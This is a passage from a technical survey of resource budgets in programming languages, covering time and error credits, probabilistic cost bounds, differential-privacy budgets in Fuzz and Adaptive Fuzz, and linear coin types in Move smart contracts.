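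Charguéraud and Pottier used time credits to verify a union-find structure, which records which items belong to the same group. They proved that its answers are correct and that its amortized time per operation is almost constant. Mével, Jourdan and Pottier later added credits to Iris, a framework for proofs about concurrent programs. *A cost-aware logical framework* (2021) highlights their use of time receipts, which are evidence that a program has taken at least a certain number of steps. Receipts can show that a failure won't happen for a very long time. For example, a 64-bit counter that increases by one a billion times a second takes over 500 years to overflow.

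As with Calf, somebody has to write these proofs, but the proofs can include arguments about pointers and shared memory that type inference cannot handle. In Atkey's method, the user describes the shape of the data at the start of each loop iteration, and a linear programming solver finds the resource amounts. For the inner loop of a merge sort, the solver filled in 15 unknown amounts and found that one unit per list element covers all the swaps. The tool in *Verifying Asymptotic Time Complexity of Imperative Programs in Isabelle* (2018) instead automatically matches the credits each call requires against those available, but the user supplies a separate function for the running time and gives hints where the tool must prove that enough credits remain.

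Writing a proof by hand may well be worth the effort for a small trusted module, such as the one that splits and locks budgets, but type inference is more practical for the programs that use the module, which people change every week.

### Total work and elapsed time

If three searches each cost $4 and take five seconds, running them in parallel still costs $12, but all three finish after five seconds. A spending cap limits a parallel program's work, which is the total number of operations, while a deadline limits its span, which is the longest chain of operations that must wait for one another. Running processes in parallel can also raise peak memory use. Two processes that each need at most 8 units may need 16 if they run together.

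An example from Moine and colleagues, with numbers filled in, begins with a task of 20 steps and then forks into two branches. The left branch takes 20 steps. The right branch takes 1 step and then forks into tasks of 20 and 10 steps. After all of these finish, a final task takes 10 steps. The work is 20 + 20 + 1 + 20 + 10 + 10 = 81, and the span is 20 + 1 + 20 + 10 = 51. By Brent's theorem, a suitable scheduler can run a program with work w and span s on p processors in time proportional to the larger of w/p and s. With two processors, w/p is 40.5, which is already less than the span, so adding more processors makes little difference.

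A proof divides work credits between the branches in the usual way. Span credits have to behave differently because time passes for both branches at once, so Moine and colleagues let a proof copy them at a fork. In the example, the proof starts with 51 span credits and uses 20 for the first task. It reserves 10 for the last task and gives each branch its own copy of the remaining 21. The left branch uses 20 of its copy. The right branch uses 1, then copies its remaining 20 for the tasks of 20 and 10 steps. The last task uses the reserved 10.

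Copying is safe because each credit is labeled with the task that may spend it, so the two branches cannot pool their copies. The proof also cannot add up the branches' leftover credits when they rejoin, since that would count the same time twice. A separate rule keeps reserved credits available after the branches rejoin.

Moine and colleagues used the logic to prove bounds for several parallel algorithms, including a merge sort, and checked all their results in the proof assistant Rocq. The bounds hold for every order in which the tasks can run, even though tasks that share memory can affect how much work the others do. The session types of Das and colleagues bound only the total work, so they can't guarantee that a program finishes by a deadline.

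### Sending a budget to another machine

All these guarantees apply to a program, or a system of processes, that one checker has accepted in full. A budget sent to another machine, like one saved to a file, is only a sequence of bytes. The sender's compiler can make the sender give up its copy, but it can't control the receiver's software. Duplicates can also appear by accident. If an acknowledgement gets lost, a network program normally sends the message again, and the receiver may then construct the same budget twice.

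Machines that share a budget need a ledger, a single authoritative record of how much remains. Each budget sent from one machine to another gets a serial number, and the ledger accepts each number only once. Single-use credentials need such a record too. The ledger must process competing requests one at a time, so it is in effect a lock for the whole network.

Nomos relies on its blockchain for this. An outside user submits a short program, which the machines that maintain the ledger check against the types of the existing contracts. Das and colleagues do not let this program bring in linear values. It can get coins only from contracts already on the ledger, so a coin never exists as bytes on the user's computer. They also describe Typecoin, Crary and Sullivan's 2015 generalization of Bitcoin, in which transactions transfer affine types instead of amounts.

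Checking a ledger before every payment is slow, and splitting the budget among machines can reduce the number of requests. A ledger with $100 might record a $40 withdrawal by each of two machines and keep $20. Each machine then divides its $40 among its processes, using types to prevent copying, and contacts the ledger again only to return unspent money or request more. If a machine fails, up to $40 may be unavailable until someone determines how much it spent, but total spending stays within $100. The total can exceed $100 if a machine restarts from an old backup, because its memory again contains the full $40 and it can spend the same money twice unless it checks the ledger first.

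## Random costs and accumulated probability of failure

Suppose a call to an outside service costs $1 and succeeds half the time, and a program retries until it succeeds. A task then costs $2 on average, but no fixed amount is certain to cover it, because any number of calls can fail in a row. The first ten calls all fail with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If 1,000 independent tasks each have a budget of $10, five times the average cost, the chance that at least one exceeds its budget is 1 − (1023/1024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 62%.

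### Deriving the average

As shown earlier, ordinary amortized analysis finds no bound for a retry loop. *Bounded Expectations* (Ngo, Carbonneaux and Hoffmann, 2017) adapts the method so that potential has to cover only the average cost. The potential required at a random choice is the probability-weighted average of what the branches require.

Let p be the potential that the retry loop needs. It pays $1 for a call. With probability 1/2 it stops and needs nothing more, and with probability 1/2 it starts again and needs p:

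p ≥ 1 + ½ × 0 + ½ × p

The smallest solution is p = 2. The calculation assumes that the chance of success is still ½ after any number of failures. If the chance drops to 1/10 after the first failure and stays there, the average cost is 1 + ½ × 10 = $6.

For an operation that takes a program from state S to a random state S′, the general condition is

Φ(S) ≥ E[cost + Φ(S′)]

where E stands for the average over the possible outcomes. Wang, Kahn and Hoffmann (2020), in *Raising Expectations*, explain that two operations can be combined if the second one's inequality holds in every state that the first can produce.

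Absynth, the tool that Ngo and colleagues built, finds such potentials by linear programming. In one of their examples, a share price rises by $1 with probability 1/4 and falls by $1 with probability 3/4. After each change a trader buys between 0 and 10 shares, with every number equally likely, and the program stops when the price reaches a set minimum. If the price starts at $110 and the minimum is $100, Absynth's formula gives an average spending of $10,550. No worst-case bound exists, since the price could keep rising. Absynth found bounds for 39 programs, many of them very close to the averages that Ngo and colleagues measured.

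Ngo and colleagues warn that replacing a random choice with its average outcome is unsound in general. Suppose a program receives either 0 or 10 items, with equal probability, and compares every pair. It makes either 0 or 45 comparisons, an average of 22.5, but would make only 10 if it received the average of 5 items.

Wang, Kahn and Hoffmann extended Resource Aware ML in the same way and let probabilities in the program's data carry potential. One of their examples amounts to a list of jobs that cost 1 unit each. Each job has a probability p of creating two more jobs, whose own probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4. The potential of a job is 1 + 5p, where the 1 covers the job itself and 5p covers the expected cost of the follow-up jobs. Those need 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2 units and 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3 units, or 5 in total, and they arise with probability p. Neither analysis covers resources that a program gives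 back after use. In 2020, Wang, Kahn and Hoffmann described bounding the peak use of such a resource in a random program as an open problem, even for proofs by hand.

The same reasoning works with credits. Moine and colleagues describe Tachis, a separation logic in which a proof may distribute credits unevenly among the outcomes of a random choice if their average stays the same. For the retry loop, a proof starts with 2 credits and spends 1 on the call. It then replaces the remaining credit with 0 credits if the call succeeds and 2 if it fails, so after a failure it has 2 credits again. *A Cost-Aware Probability Monad for Liquid Haskell* (2026) puts average costs into the types of a version of Haskell whose types can include logical conditions. Several of its examples need little guidance from the programmer, while harder ones need interactive proofs.

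### Variance and the chance of a large bill

An average limits the chance of a large bill, but only weakly. Markov's inequality states that a nonnegative cost reaches an amount a with probability at most its mean divided by a. For a retry task with a mean cost of $2, the bound on the probability of reaching $11 is 2/11, or about 18%, while the true probability is about 0.1%.

The second moment s, which is the mean of the squared cost, gives a better bound. If b is the cost that remains after the first call, the squared cost is (1 + b)² = 1 + 2b + b². Since b is 0 half the time and the cost of a fresh task otherwise, its mean is 1 and its mean square is s/2. Hence s = 1 + 2 × 1 + s/2, so s = 6. The variance, which measures spread around the mean, is the second moment minus the square of the mean, here 6 − 4 = 2. By Cantelli's inequality, a cost with variance v exceeds its mean by t or more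 with probability at most v/(v + t²).

| What is known about the cost | Bound on the chance of reaching $11 |
|---|---|
| mean 2 | 2/11 = 18% |
| second moment 6 | 6/121 = 5.0% |
| mean 2 and variance 2 | 2/83 = 2.4% |
| every probability | 1/1,024 = 0.1% |

*Central Moment Analysis for Cost Accumulators in Probabilistic Programs* (Wang, Hoffmann and Reps, 2020) presents a tool that automates such calculations. The variance is the second moment minus the square of the mean, so bounding it from above requires a lower bound on the mean as well as an upper bound on the second moment. The main example is a random walk that has to cover a distance d in steps of uniformly random length between −1 and 2. For d = 100, the mean number of steps is at most 204. The chance of needing 400 or more steps is at most 51% using the mean, 26% using the second moment, and 5.5% using the variance. Only the variance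 bound tends to zero as d grows.

Bounds based on a fixed number of moments shrink rather slowly as the limit rises. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024) contrasts them with an older method whose bounds shrink exponentially, but that method requires a measure of the program's progress that changes by at most a fixed amount in each step.

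Variance also helps to set a budget for many tasks together. The variances of independent tasks add up, so 1,000 independent retry tasks have a mean total cost of $2,000 and a variance of 2,000. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability that they cost $2,200 or more is at most 2,000/42,000, or about 4.8%. If all the tasks instead call the same server at the same moments, and their calls succeed or fail together, the mean is still $2,000, but there is a 1/4 probability that the first two rounds of calls both fail and the bill is at least $3,000.

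*The Best of Times, the Worst of Times* (Zhou, Wang and Reps, 2026) explains why averages are harder to combine when a program waits for parallel tasks. Suppose a program waits for two tasks, and the first takes exactly one hour. If the second also takes exactly one hour, the program waits one hour. If the second takes either no time or two hours, with equal probability, the average wait is an hour and a half, even though that task still averages one hour. The paper's tool therefore records the exact probabilities of short durations and approximates the rest, with a guaranteed limit on the error. In the paper's tests, the tool's bounds on the chance of missing a deadline were 23 to 90 times tighter than those from Markov's inequality. The method requires the parallel tasks to be independent.

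Capping the cost still requires a limit on attempts. With a limit of ten, a task never costs more than $10, but one task in 1,024 ends without an answer. The limit turns an uncertain cost into a probability of failure, which accumulates over a sequence of tasks much as spending does.

### Adding up failure probabilities

The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, a rule called the union bound. If 1,000 actions each fail with probability at most 0.0001, the probability that at least one fails is at most 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1.

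The bound holds even if the actions are not independent. If they are independent and each fails with probability exactly 0.0001, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%. If at most one action can fail per run, it is exactly 10%. If the actions all fail together or not at all, it is 0.01%. The bound is less informative when the sum of the probabilities is large. For 1,000 retry tasks with a limit of ten attempts each, it gives 98%, compared with the true 62%. Raising the limit to twenty reduces the bound to 0.1% but raises the tasks' maximum total cost from $10,000 to $20,000.

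Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *A program logic for union bounds*, built this addition into a logic. Its judgements have the form

⊢_β c : Φ ⟹ Ψ

which means that if the program c starts in a state that satisfies Φ, then Ψ holds afterwards except with probability at most β. The rules resemble those for costs. Failure probabilities add up over a sequence, a loop of at most k rounds has k times the failure probability of one round, and an if-statement has the larger of its branches' probabilities.

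### The condition on histories

A bound of 0.0001 on each action's probability of failure is easy to misread when an agent chooses its actions one at a time. For the 17th action, the sum must use a bound on the probability of failure in the actual run, where the first 16 results influenced which action the agent chose. A bound that holds only on average over some other collection of actions is not enough.

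The failure bounds can be added if each one holds after every possible history (every sequence of earlier choices and results). If each of 1,000 actions fails with probability at most 0.0001 after every history, then its average probability of failure over the histories is also at most 0.0001, whatever the probabilities of the histories, and the total for all the actions is at most 0.1. The number of actions also needs a limit, because each one adds to the total.

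Barthe and colleagues include this condition in the definition of a judgement, which must hold for every starting state that satisfies Φ, not just a typical one. Earlier steps have to establish Φ, and the sum already includes the probability that they fail to. The logic can therefore handle an adversary, unknown outside code that chooses each input after seeing the previous outputs. In one example, a program adds random noise to its answers to Q questions from such an adversary. The proof divides the total failure probability β equally among the Q answers and an initial step, so each gets β/(Q + 1). With 999 questions and β = 0.1, each share is 0.0001. More questions require a wider margin of error, but the margin grows only with the logarithm of (Q + 1)/β. Going from 999 questions to 9,999 widens it by a quarter.

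### Error credits

In the logic of Barthe and colleagues, the failure probability is part of the judgement, so a proof cannot store some of it or let it depend on a result. *Higher-order probabilistic adversarial computations* (2021) extended the logic to programs that pass functions as values, but kept the probability in the judgement. *Error Credits* (Aguirre, Haselwarter and colleagues, 2024) made the probability a resource instead, in a logic called Eris that was inspired by time credits. A proof that owns ε error credits may allow failure with probability up to ε.

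Eris's main theorem states that if a proof starts with ε credits, the program crashes or returns a wrong result with probability at most ε. The basic version counts a program that runs forever as correct, and a second version counts it as a failure. A proof can split its credits, for example dividing 0.1 credits into 1,000 portions of 0.0001 and spending one portion on each action. It can discard credits but not create them. With a whole credit it can prove anything, because a failure probability is never more than 1.

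In Eris, a proof can distribute error credits unevenly across the outcomes of a random choice as long as it preserves their average. Suppose a program first draws the number of its actions, with every number from 0 to 1,000 equally likely, and each action fails with probability at most 0.0001. Using the largest possible number of actions bounds the probability of failure by 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1. A proof in Eris needs only 0.05 credits, because it can assign 0.0001 × n credits to the case of n actions, and the average of n is 500.

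Error credits also allow amortization. Suppose a program gives each of 100 items a random code from a million possibilities, and two items with the same code cause an error. The probability that a new item causes an error rises from zero for the first item to at most 99 in a million for the last. These bounds add up to (0 + 1 + … + 99)/1,000,000 = 0.00495. A library can require the same 0.0000495 credits for every item and save the early surplus for later items, so its users do not need to know how many codes are taken. Aguirre and colleagues prove amortized bounds of this kind for hash functions, which assign such codes.

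Recent logics apply error credits to harder settings. *Contextual Refinement of Higher-Order Concurrent Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2025) presents Foxtrot, which uses them to show that one program can replace another when both make random choices and run several threads. *Elton* (Li, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) addresses unknown code that runs after a random choice. Suppose an adversary guesses a number, and a program then draws a secret from 10,000 equally likely numbers. A proof in Eris can spend 0.0001 credits to rule out the one draw that matches the guess. If the program draws the secret first, the adversary's chance is the same provided it cannot read the secret, but the Eris proof no longer works because the number to rule out is not yet known at the time of the draw. Elton postpones the draw inside the proof until the program needs the secret, and Li and colleagues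 prove that this does not change the program's results.

In another of their examples, a program stores the result of a fair coin flip and gives an adversary two operations, one that flips the coin again and one that turns it over. However often the adversary uses them, the coin still shows heads with probability 1/2, because the adversary cannot read the result and so cannot base its choices on it. If it could read the coin, it could turn over every tail and produce heads every time.

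### Why a measured failure rate is not enough

Suppose a checker wrongly approved 100 of a million past payments, a rate of 0.0001. Suppose 10,000 of those payments were unusual, such as payments to new suppliers in foreign currencies, and all 100 errors were among them. The checker's error rate is then 1% for unusual payments and zero for the rest. If an agent makes 1,000 payments and all of them are unusual, the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. The rate of 0.0001 was correct for the past payments, but it doesn't apply to the agent's payments because only 1% of the past payments were unusual.

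Even an agent that intends no harm will tend to find offers with mistakes in them if it searches for the cheapest one, and it may turn to unusual suppliers because the ordinary ones have refused. An opponent can do more damage by searching for a single input that the checker wrongly accepts and submitting it repeatedly.

Estimates of average cost have the same weakness if they rely on measured frequencies. Wang, Kahn and Hoffmann describe a method that runs a program on small, representative inputs, records how often it takes each branch, and replaces the branches with coin flips. One of their examples searches a list for an element that passes a test, using 1 unit for each element that fails. If half the elements in the sample pass, the estimate is 1 unit, however long the list is. But on a list of 1,000 elements that all fail, the search uses 1,000 units.

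A bound can hold for every input if the randomness comes from the check rather than from the cases. The Miller–Rabin test, which Aguirre and colleagues mention as an example of an algorithm with a small chance of error, decides whether a number is prime by trying randomly chosen candidates. If an odd number is not prime, at most a quarter of the candidates fail to reveal this. Seven independent candidates therefore all fail with probability at most 1 in 16,384, or about 0.00006, even if an opponent picked the number. The opponent must not be able to predict the candidates, because it could then look for a non-prime number that passes with those seven.

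## Differential privacy: a budget for steps chosen one at a time

Budgets for steps not known in advance are most fully developed in differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about people while revealing little about any one of them. An analyst sends queries to a curator, who holds a database, such as a hospital's patient records, and adds random noise to every answer. The analyst usually chooses the next query after seeing the last answer.

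The number ε (epsilon) measures how much privacy a query uses up. A randomized query q is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases b and b′ that differ by one person's record, and any set S of possible answers,

Pr[q(b) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[q(b′) ∈ S]

For ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105. *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger* (Reed and Pierce, 2010) gives the example of a patient who fears losing their health insurance because of the answer to a query. If the risk is 5% without their record in the database, it is at most about 5.5% with it.

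If an analyst makes two such queries, the factors multiply, so the epsilons add: e^0.1 × e^0.1 = e^0.2. A budget of 1.0 allows ten queries at 0.1, which could raise the patient's risk from 5% to at most 13.6%. Without a budget, an analyst could remove the noise by repeating a query and averaging the answers. If the noise typically shifts an answer by 10, the average of 10,000 answers is off by only about 0.1, close enough to reveal an exact count. At ε = 0.1 each, those queries would need a budget of 1,000. Once the budget is gone, nobody may query the database again, and Reed and Pierce state that the curator must destroy it.

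### Sensitivity types in Fuzz

The amount of noise a query needs depends on its sensitivity, which is how much the output can change when the input changes by one unit. For a database, one unit is the addition or removal of one record. The function 2x has sensitivity 2, while x² has no finite sensitivity because its slope grows without bound.

Reed and Pierce designed Fuzz, a language in which a variable's grade records sensitivity instead of a number of uses. The arithmetic is the same as for counting uses. If x changes by one unit, the components of the pair (x, x) change by two units in total, so x has grade 2.

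The query "How many patients are over 40?" looks like this in slightly simplified notation:

```
count = λb. add_noise(size(filter(over_40, b)))
```

The checker works from the inside out:

- Adding or removing one patient changes the filtered database by at most one record, so b has grade 1 in filter(over_40, b).
- Changing a database by one record changes its size by at most 1, so b has grade 1 × 1 = 1 in the count.
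- A result with sensitivity c needs noise of scale c/ε, which is 1/0.1 = 10 here.

The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero. With scale 10, the noise shifts the count by 10 on average and by more than 30 about 5% of the time. The query has type DB ⊸ #ℝ, where # marks a random result.

A count of several thousand patients is still useful with this much noise. The query "How many patients are over 40 and named John Doe?" also has sensitivity 1 and gets the same noise, but its true answer is at most 1, so the noise hides it. If the analyst multiplies the answer by 1,000 to make it stand out, the sensitivity rises to 1,000 and the noise scale to 10,000. A sum of incomes has no finite sensitivity, since a single record could contain any amount. Fuzz's built-in sum therefore limits each record's contribution to between −1 and 1.

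Fuzz uses the same grades to add up epsilons. Reed and Pierce define the distance between two distributions of answers so that a randomized query that gives the database grade n uses n × ε of the privacy budget. A program that sends database b to two noisy queries gives b grade 2, so it uses 2ε. The program can use a published answer any number of times, because further calculations on it reveal nothing more about the database.

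One of their examples looks for clusters in a set of points by repeatedly improving a guess at the clusters' centers. Each round computes a noisy sum of the x-coordinates, a noisy sum of the y-coordinates and a noisy count of the points in every cluster. Because each point belongs to just one cluster, a round uses 3ε of the privacy budget however many clusters there are, and two rounds use 6ε. In three runs on 12,500 artificial points, with 6ε set to 0.05, the program usually came reasonably close to the true centers.

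Fuzz requires every grade to be a constant, so a checker cannot give one type to a program that runs n rounds when n comes from the input. *Linear Dependent Types for Differential Privacy* (Gaboardi et al., 2013) introduced DFuzz, which lets types refer to such values, much as dℓPCF does. The clustering program can then be typed as 3nε-differentially private. With ε = 0.01 and a privacy budget of 0.6, it can run for up to 20 rounds.

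But some steps use an amount of the privacy budget that depends on earlier noisy answers. For example, an analyst may first select the most informative columns of a database and then train a model on only those columns, and the budget used in training depends on how many were selected. Winograd-Cort, Haeberlen and colleagues (2017) report in *A Framework for Adaptive Differential Privacy* that it has been difficult to capture the total budget use of such programs with purely static methods.

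### When adding epsilons overstates the cost

Adding epsilons assumes that every answer reveals as much as possible about the same person. The privacy loss of an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability if the person is in the database to its probability if they are not. For a query with ε = 0.1, the loss is between −0.1 and 0.1. Some answers are more likely if the person is present and others if they are absent, so over many queries the losses partly cancel.

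The advanced composition theorem, which Dwork and colleagues published in 2010, takes advantage of this. For k queries that each cost ε, the total cost is

k × ε × (e^ε − 1) + ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ))

The first term allows for the average loss, which is small for each query but adds up, and the second allows for chance variation, which grows only with the square root of the number of queries. The number δ (delta) is roughly the probability that the loss exceeds the bound.

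For 100 queries at ε = 0.1 each, simple addition gives a total of 10. With δ = 0.00001, the theorem gives 10 × 0.105 + 0.1 × √(200 × 11.51), which is about 1.05 + 4.80 = 5.85. For ten queries it gives 1.62, which is worse than the simple sum of 1.0. At this ε and δ, the theorem gives a lower total than addition only for 29 or more queries.

Money offers no such saving. A hundred payments of $10 always cost $1,000, because no payment can turn out negative and offset another.

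### Choosing epsilon along the way

The advanced theorem lets an analyst choose each query after seeing earlier answers, but the number of queries and their ε values must be fixed at the start. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that keeps querying until a noisy answer exceeds a threshold. The program could make any number of queries, so no ε chosen in advance describes its privacy loss.

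Rogers and colleagues show that it is not valid in general to wait until the program stops and then apply the theorem, for example to get a total privacy loss of 5.85 from 100 queries at 0.1. Suppose an analyst knows every record except John Doe's. After each answer, she can calculate how strongly the answers so far suggest that he is in the database, and she can stop when the evidence is unusually strong. The theorem limits the chance of a large loss after a number of queries fixed beforehand, but she can check after every answer and so has many chances to find one.

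Simple addition remains valid, because the loss from each answer never exceeds that query's ε, whatever the analyst does. To improve on addition, Rogers and colleagues define two tools:

- A privacy filter enforces a budget. Before each query, it takes the epsilons of all earlier queries and of the proposed one, and decides whether to continue or halt. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss does not exceed the budget while the filter allows queries.
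- A privacy odometer needs no budget. It gives a running upper bound on the loss so far, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of these bounds is correct.

Their advanced filter has the same general form as the advanced theorem but larger constants. The next table applies the formulas, as Winograd-Cort and colleagues state them, to queries at 0.1 with δ = 0.00001.

| Queries | Simple addition | Advanced theorem, number fixed in advance | Budget the advanced filter needs |
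|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.62 | 2.42 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.85 | 7.98 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 | 28.7 |

For 100 queries, the freedom to choose along the way raises the cost from 5.85 to 7.98, which is still less than 10.

An odometer is harder to design than a filter because its bound must be correct wherever the analyst stops, while a filter enforces only one limit. Rogers and colleagues prove that in some cases no odometer can match their filter. Their odometer's bound exceeds the advanced theorem's by a factor that grows extremely slowly, no faster than √(log log n) for a database of n records. For a million records, the factor is about 1.6, using natural logarithms and ignoring constants.

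Other researchers found tighter composition theorems for fixed epsilons. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that the optimal formula is computationally intractable, and that several newer definitions of privacy give better totals only for restricted classes of queries. The paper's filters match the advanced theorem's bounds, including the constants, which removes most of the penalty for choosing epsilons along the way.

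### Adaptive Fuzz

Winograd-Cort and colleagues combined Fuzz's type checker with a filter in a language called Adaptive Fuzz. The analyst's program runs in an "adaptive mode", where it can use loops, conditions and earlier answers freely but has no access to the database. To make a query, it calls an operation named runfuzz with a value for ε and a piece of code. The system then proceeds as follows:

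1. It simplifies the code using everything the program has computed so far. If an earlier answer led the program to choose 23 columns, the number 23 now appears in the code as a constant, and the system can write out a loop over the columns step by step.
2. The Fuzz type checker tries to prove that the simplified code is ε-differentially private for the stated ε.
3. The filter checks whether the budget covers this ε together with those of all earlier queries. It tries simple addition first and the advanced filter second, because addition is better for a few expensive queries.
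4. If both checks succeed, the system runs the code on the database, draws one random answer and returns it to the program.

If either check fails, the program receives a failure value and can try a query that uses less of the privacy budget. The refusal reveals nothing about the patients, because it depends only on the code, the epsilons and answers already published.

Because the type checker examines each query just before it runs, plain Fuzz is enough. Winograd-Cort and colleagues consider the combination essentially as expressive as DFuzz, without the more complicated types. They prove that the whole sequence of answers stays within the budget for any analyst's program, even one written to extract as much information as possible. This guarantee requires only the checker, the filter and the system that runs the queries to be correct. The same arrangement could also suit AI agents.

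As with the $100, an analyst who could return to an earlier state of the budget could spend the same budget twice. Linear types could prevent this, but Adaptive Fuzz doesn't need them here because the analyst's program never holds the curator's state, which includes the list of epsilons spent so far. The surrounding system uses each state for one accepted query and then replaces it with the updated one.

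### Results on census data

Winograd-Cort and colleagues tested the language on one million records from the 1990 US census. Their program had to predict from 145 columns whether a person earned more than $50,000. The total budget was 0.5, and δ was about one in a billion. The program used gradient descent, starting with a weight of zero for each column and improving the weights in rounds. In each round it made 145 queries, one per column.

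Each query adds up one number between 0 and 1 per person and doubles the sum, so its sensitivity is 2. At ε = 1/2,048, it needs noise of scale 2 × 2,048 = 4,096. The program then multiplies the result by two and divides it by the number of records, one million, which reduces the noise scale to about 0.008.

| ε per query | Rounds with simple addition | Rounds with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,024 | 3 | 18 |
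| 1/2,048 | 7 | 72 |
| 1/4,096 | 14 | 290 |
| 1/8,192 | 28 | 1,163 |

At ε = 1/1,024, the extra rounds improved accuracy by 30%. More rounds did not always help, because halving ε doubles the noise, and at 1/4,096 and below the noise overwhelmed the signal. Winograd-Cort and colleagues suggest that an analyst who wants to save some of the privacy budget for other work would choose 1/2,048 and stop after 15 to 20 rounds.

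The advanced theorem would have allowed over 150 rounds at 1/2,048, compared with 72 for the filter. But the analyst would have had to choose that number before seeing any result, and stopping early would have wasted the remaining rounds.

In a second experiment, the program selected the most useful columns and then trained on those. At ε = 1/1,024 it selected 23 columns, so each round of training needed 23 queries instead of 145. The budget lasted 109 rounds instead of 18, and accuracy improved by a further 20%.

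The gains in the number of rounds follow from the formulas, so they hold for any data. The gains in accuracy are less certain because they come from one data set and a single run for each setting. The comparison between settings also used the true prediction errors, which a real analyst could only estimate, and estimating them would use more of the privacy budget.

The programmer also has to decide how much work to put into each query. With 145 separate queries per round, the budget can run out in the middle of a round, wasting the part already used on that round. If the whole round is a single query, the system accepts or refuses all of it. But the type checker uses simple addition within a query, so it counts the full 145 × ε against the budget, while the filter would probably count less for separate queries.

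### Later systems and remaining leaks

The filter does not depend on how the checker establishes each query's ε, so a more capable checker can replace the one from Fuzz. *Fuzzi* (Zhang, Roth and colleagues, 2019) combines sensitivity types with a more general logic, in which experts can prove the privacy of operations that the types alone cannot handle. Its checker derived tight sensitivity bounds for the four private machine-learning algorithms that the team implemented.

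All these guarantees cover only the answers the system publishes, and they assume ideal random noise. The Adaptive Fuzz prototype uses an ordinary pseudo-random generator, which could weaken the guarantee, though a cryptographically secure one could replace it. An analyst could also learn whether John Doe is in the database by writing a query that takes an hour if he is and a second if he is not, however much noise the curator adds to the answer. Haeberlen and colleagues addressed such timing attacks for Fuzz in 2011, but Adaptive Fuzz does not include their defenses.

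## Money as a linear value in smart contracts

Das and colleagues tried Nomos on nine small programs. Move, another language in which coins are linear values, runs on public blockchains such as Sui and Aptos, where its programs, called smart contracts, hold real money. *Resources* (Blackshear, Dill and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version of Move built for Libra, a payment network that Facebook was planning.

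On the Ethereum blockchain, a contract often records its customers' money as a list of integers, one per customer. In Blackshear and colleagues' example of a bank, a customer loses money if the program fails to add a deposit to their integer. If the program adds the deposit twice, the customer can withdraw other people's money. Ethereum's contract language checks for neither mistake, because it allows any arithmetic on integers. In Move, the coin itself is a value. The bank's deposit function takes a coin and returns a credit slip, which the customer can later exchange for money.

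The slip also prevents re-entrancy attacks. In the Ethereum version of the bank, the withdrawal function sends the money before setting the customer's integer to zero. Sending money can run the recipient's code, which can call the withdrawal function again before the integer changes. An attacker used this method to steal more than $60 million from a contract called the DAO. In the Move version, the withdrawal function uses up the slip before it pays, so the recipient has no slip left for a second call.

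### Abilities

In current versions of Move, a type's declaration lists which of four "abilities" its values have. *Abilities*, a chapter of the online language guide The Move Book, defines them. The table compares an integer with a coin on Sui.

| Ability | What a program may do with the value | Integer | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy | duplicate it | yes | no |
| drop | discard or overwrite it | yes | no |
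| store | keep it inside another stored value | yes | yes |
| key | store it as an object in its own right | no | yes |

On Sui, "store" also lets code outside the module that defines an object's type transfer the object. "Copy" corresponds to contraction and "drop" to weakening, so a type with neither is linear and a type with "drop" but not "copy" is affine. A container can have "copy" only if everything inside it does, so a program cannot duplicate a coin by putting it in a container and copying the container.

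The following function receives a coin and sends 60 units of it to a shop. The argument ctx holds information that Sui needs to create a new object.

```
public fun pay(mut coin: Coin<SUI>, shop: address,
               ctx: &mut TxContext): Coin<SUI> {
    let payment = coin.split(60, ctx);
    transfer::public_transfer(payment, shop);
    coin
}
```

If the coin is worth 100 units, the shop gets 60 and the last line returns the other 40 to the caller. The next two functions do not compile:

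```
public fun pay_twice(coin: Coin<SUI>, shop: address, landlord: address) {
    transfer::public_transfer(coin, shop);
    transfer::public_transfer(coin, landlord);  // error: coin has moved
}

public fun lose_change(mut coin: Coin<SUI>, shop: address,
                       ctx: &mut TxContext) {
    let payment = coin.split(60, ctx);
    transfer::public_transfer(payment, shop);
}                                               // error: coin is left over
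```

The first would need "copy" and the second would need "drop". Like the Budget type earlier, a coin's type does not include its amount. If the coin is worth only 50 units, the split fails while the program runs. The blockchain then undoes the whole transaction, so the coin stays with its owner. The abilities also do not stop a program from sending a coin to the wrong address, because sending it counts as using it.

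### Minting

Move programs consist of modules, and only the module that defines a type can build or take apart values of that type. Any other module that needs a new coin has to call the coin module's mint function, which requires a value of type TreasuryCap. This value is a capability, meaning that it can't be forged and that holding it permits an operation. According to The Move Book's *Balance and Coin*, minting adds to a recorded total supply and destroying coins subtracts from it, so the total always equals the sum of all balances.

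The withBudget function did not limit how many budgets a program could create. Sui sets such a limit for currencies. In the usual method, a currency's set-up function runs once, when its author publishes the module. The function receives a value that exists only once, and creating the currency consumes it. Each currency therefore has a single TreasuryCap. Its owner can still mint any amount, unless they permanently fix the supply, which consumes the TreasuryCap.

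Blackshear and colleagues prove a conservation theorem for Move. They give each coin or similar value a unique tag and show that the tags present after a run are the initial ones, plus any created and minus any destroyed by the modules that define those values. The proof covers a single transaction without function calls, though they consider the extension to calls straightforward.

The theorem covers values but not the amounts inside them, so it does not rule out a faulty split operation like the one described earlier. Blackshear and colleagues give another example it allows, a bank that credits every customer with 7 units regardless of what they paid in. But only the coin module can change what a coin is worth, so a reviewer checking whether coins keep their value needs to read only that module.

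On a public blockchain, an attacker can avoid the compiler's checks by hand-writing bytecode, the low-level instructions that the blockchain runs. A program called the bytecode verifier therefore repeats the checks before it admits a module. The guarantees depend on this verifier, which has had faults. Zellic's *The Billion Dollar Move Bug* describes a flaw in a component the verifier relies on, which would have let attackers bypass some of the checks.

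### Loans that the borrower must repay

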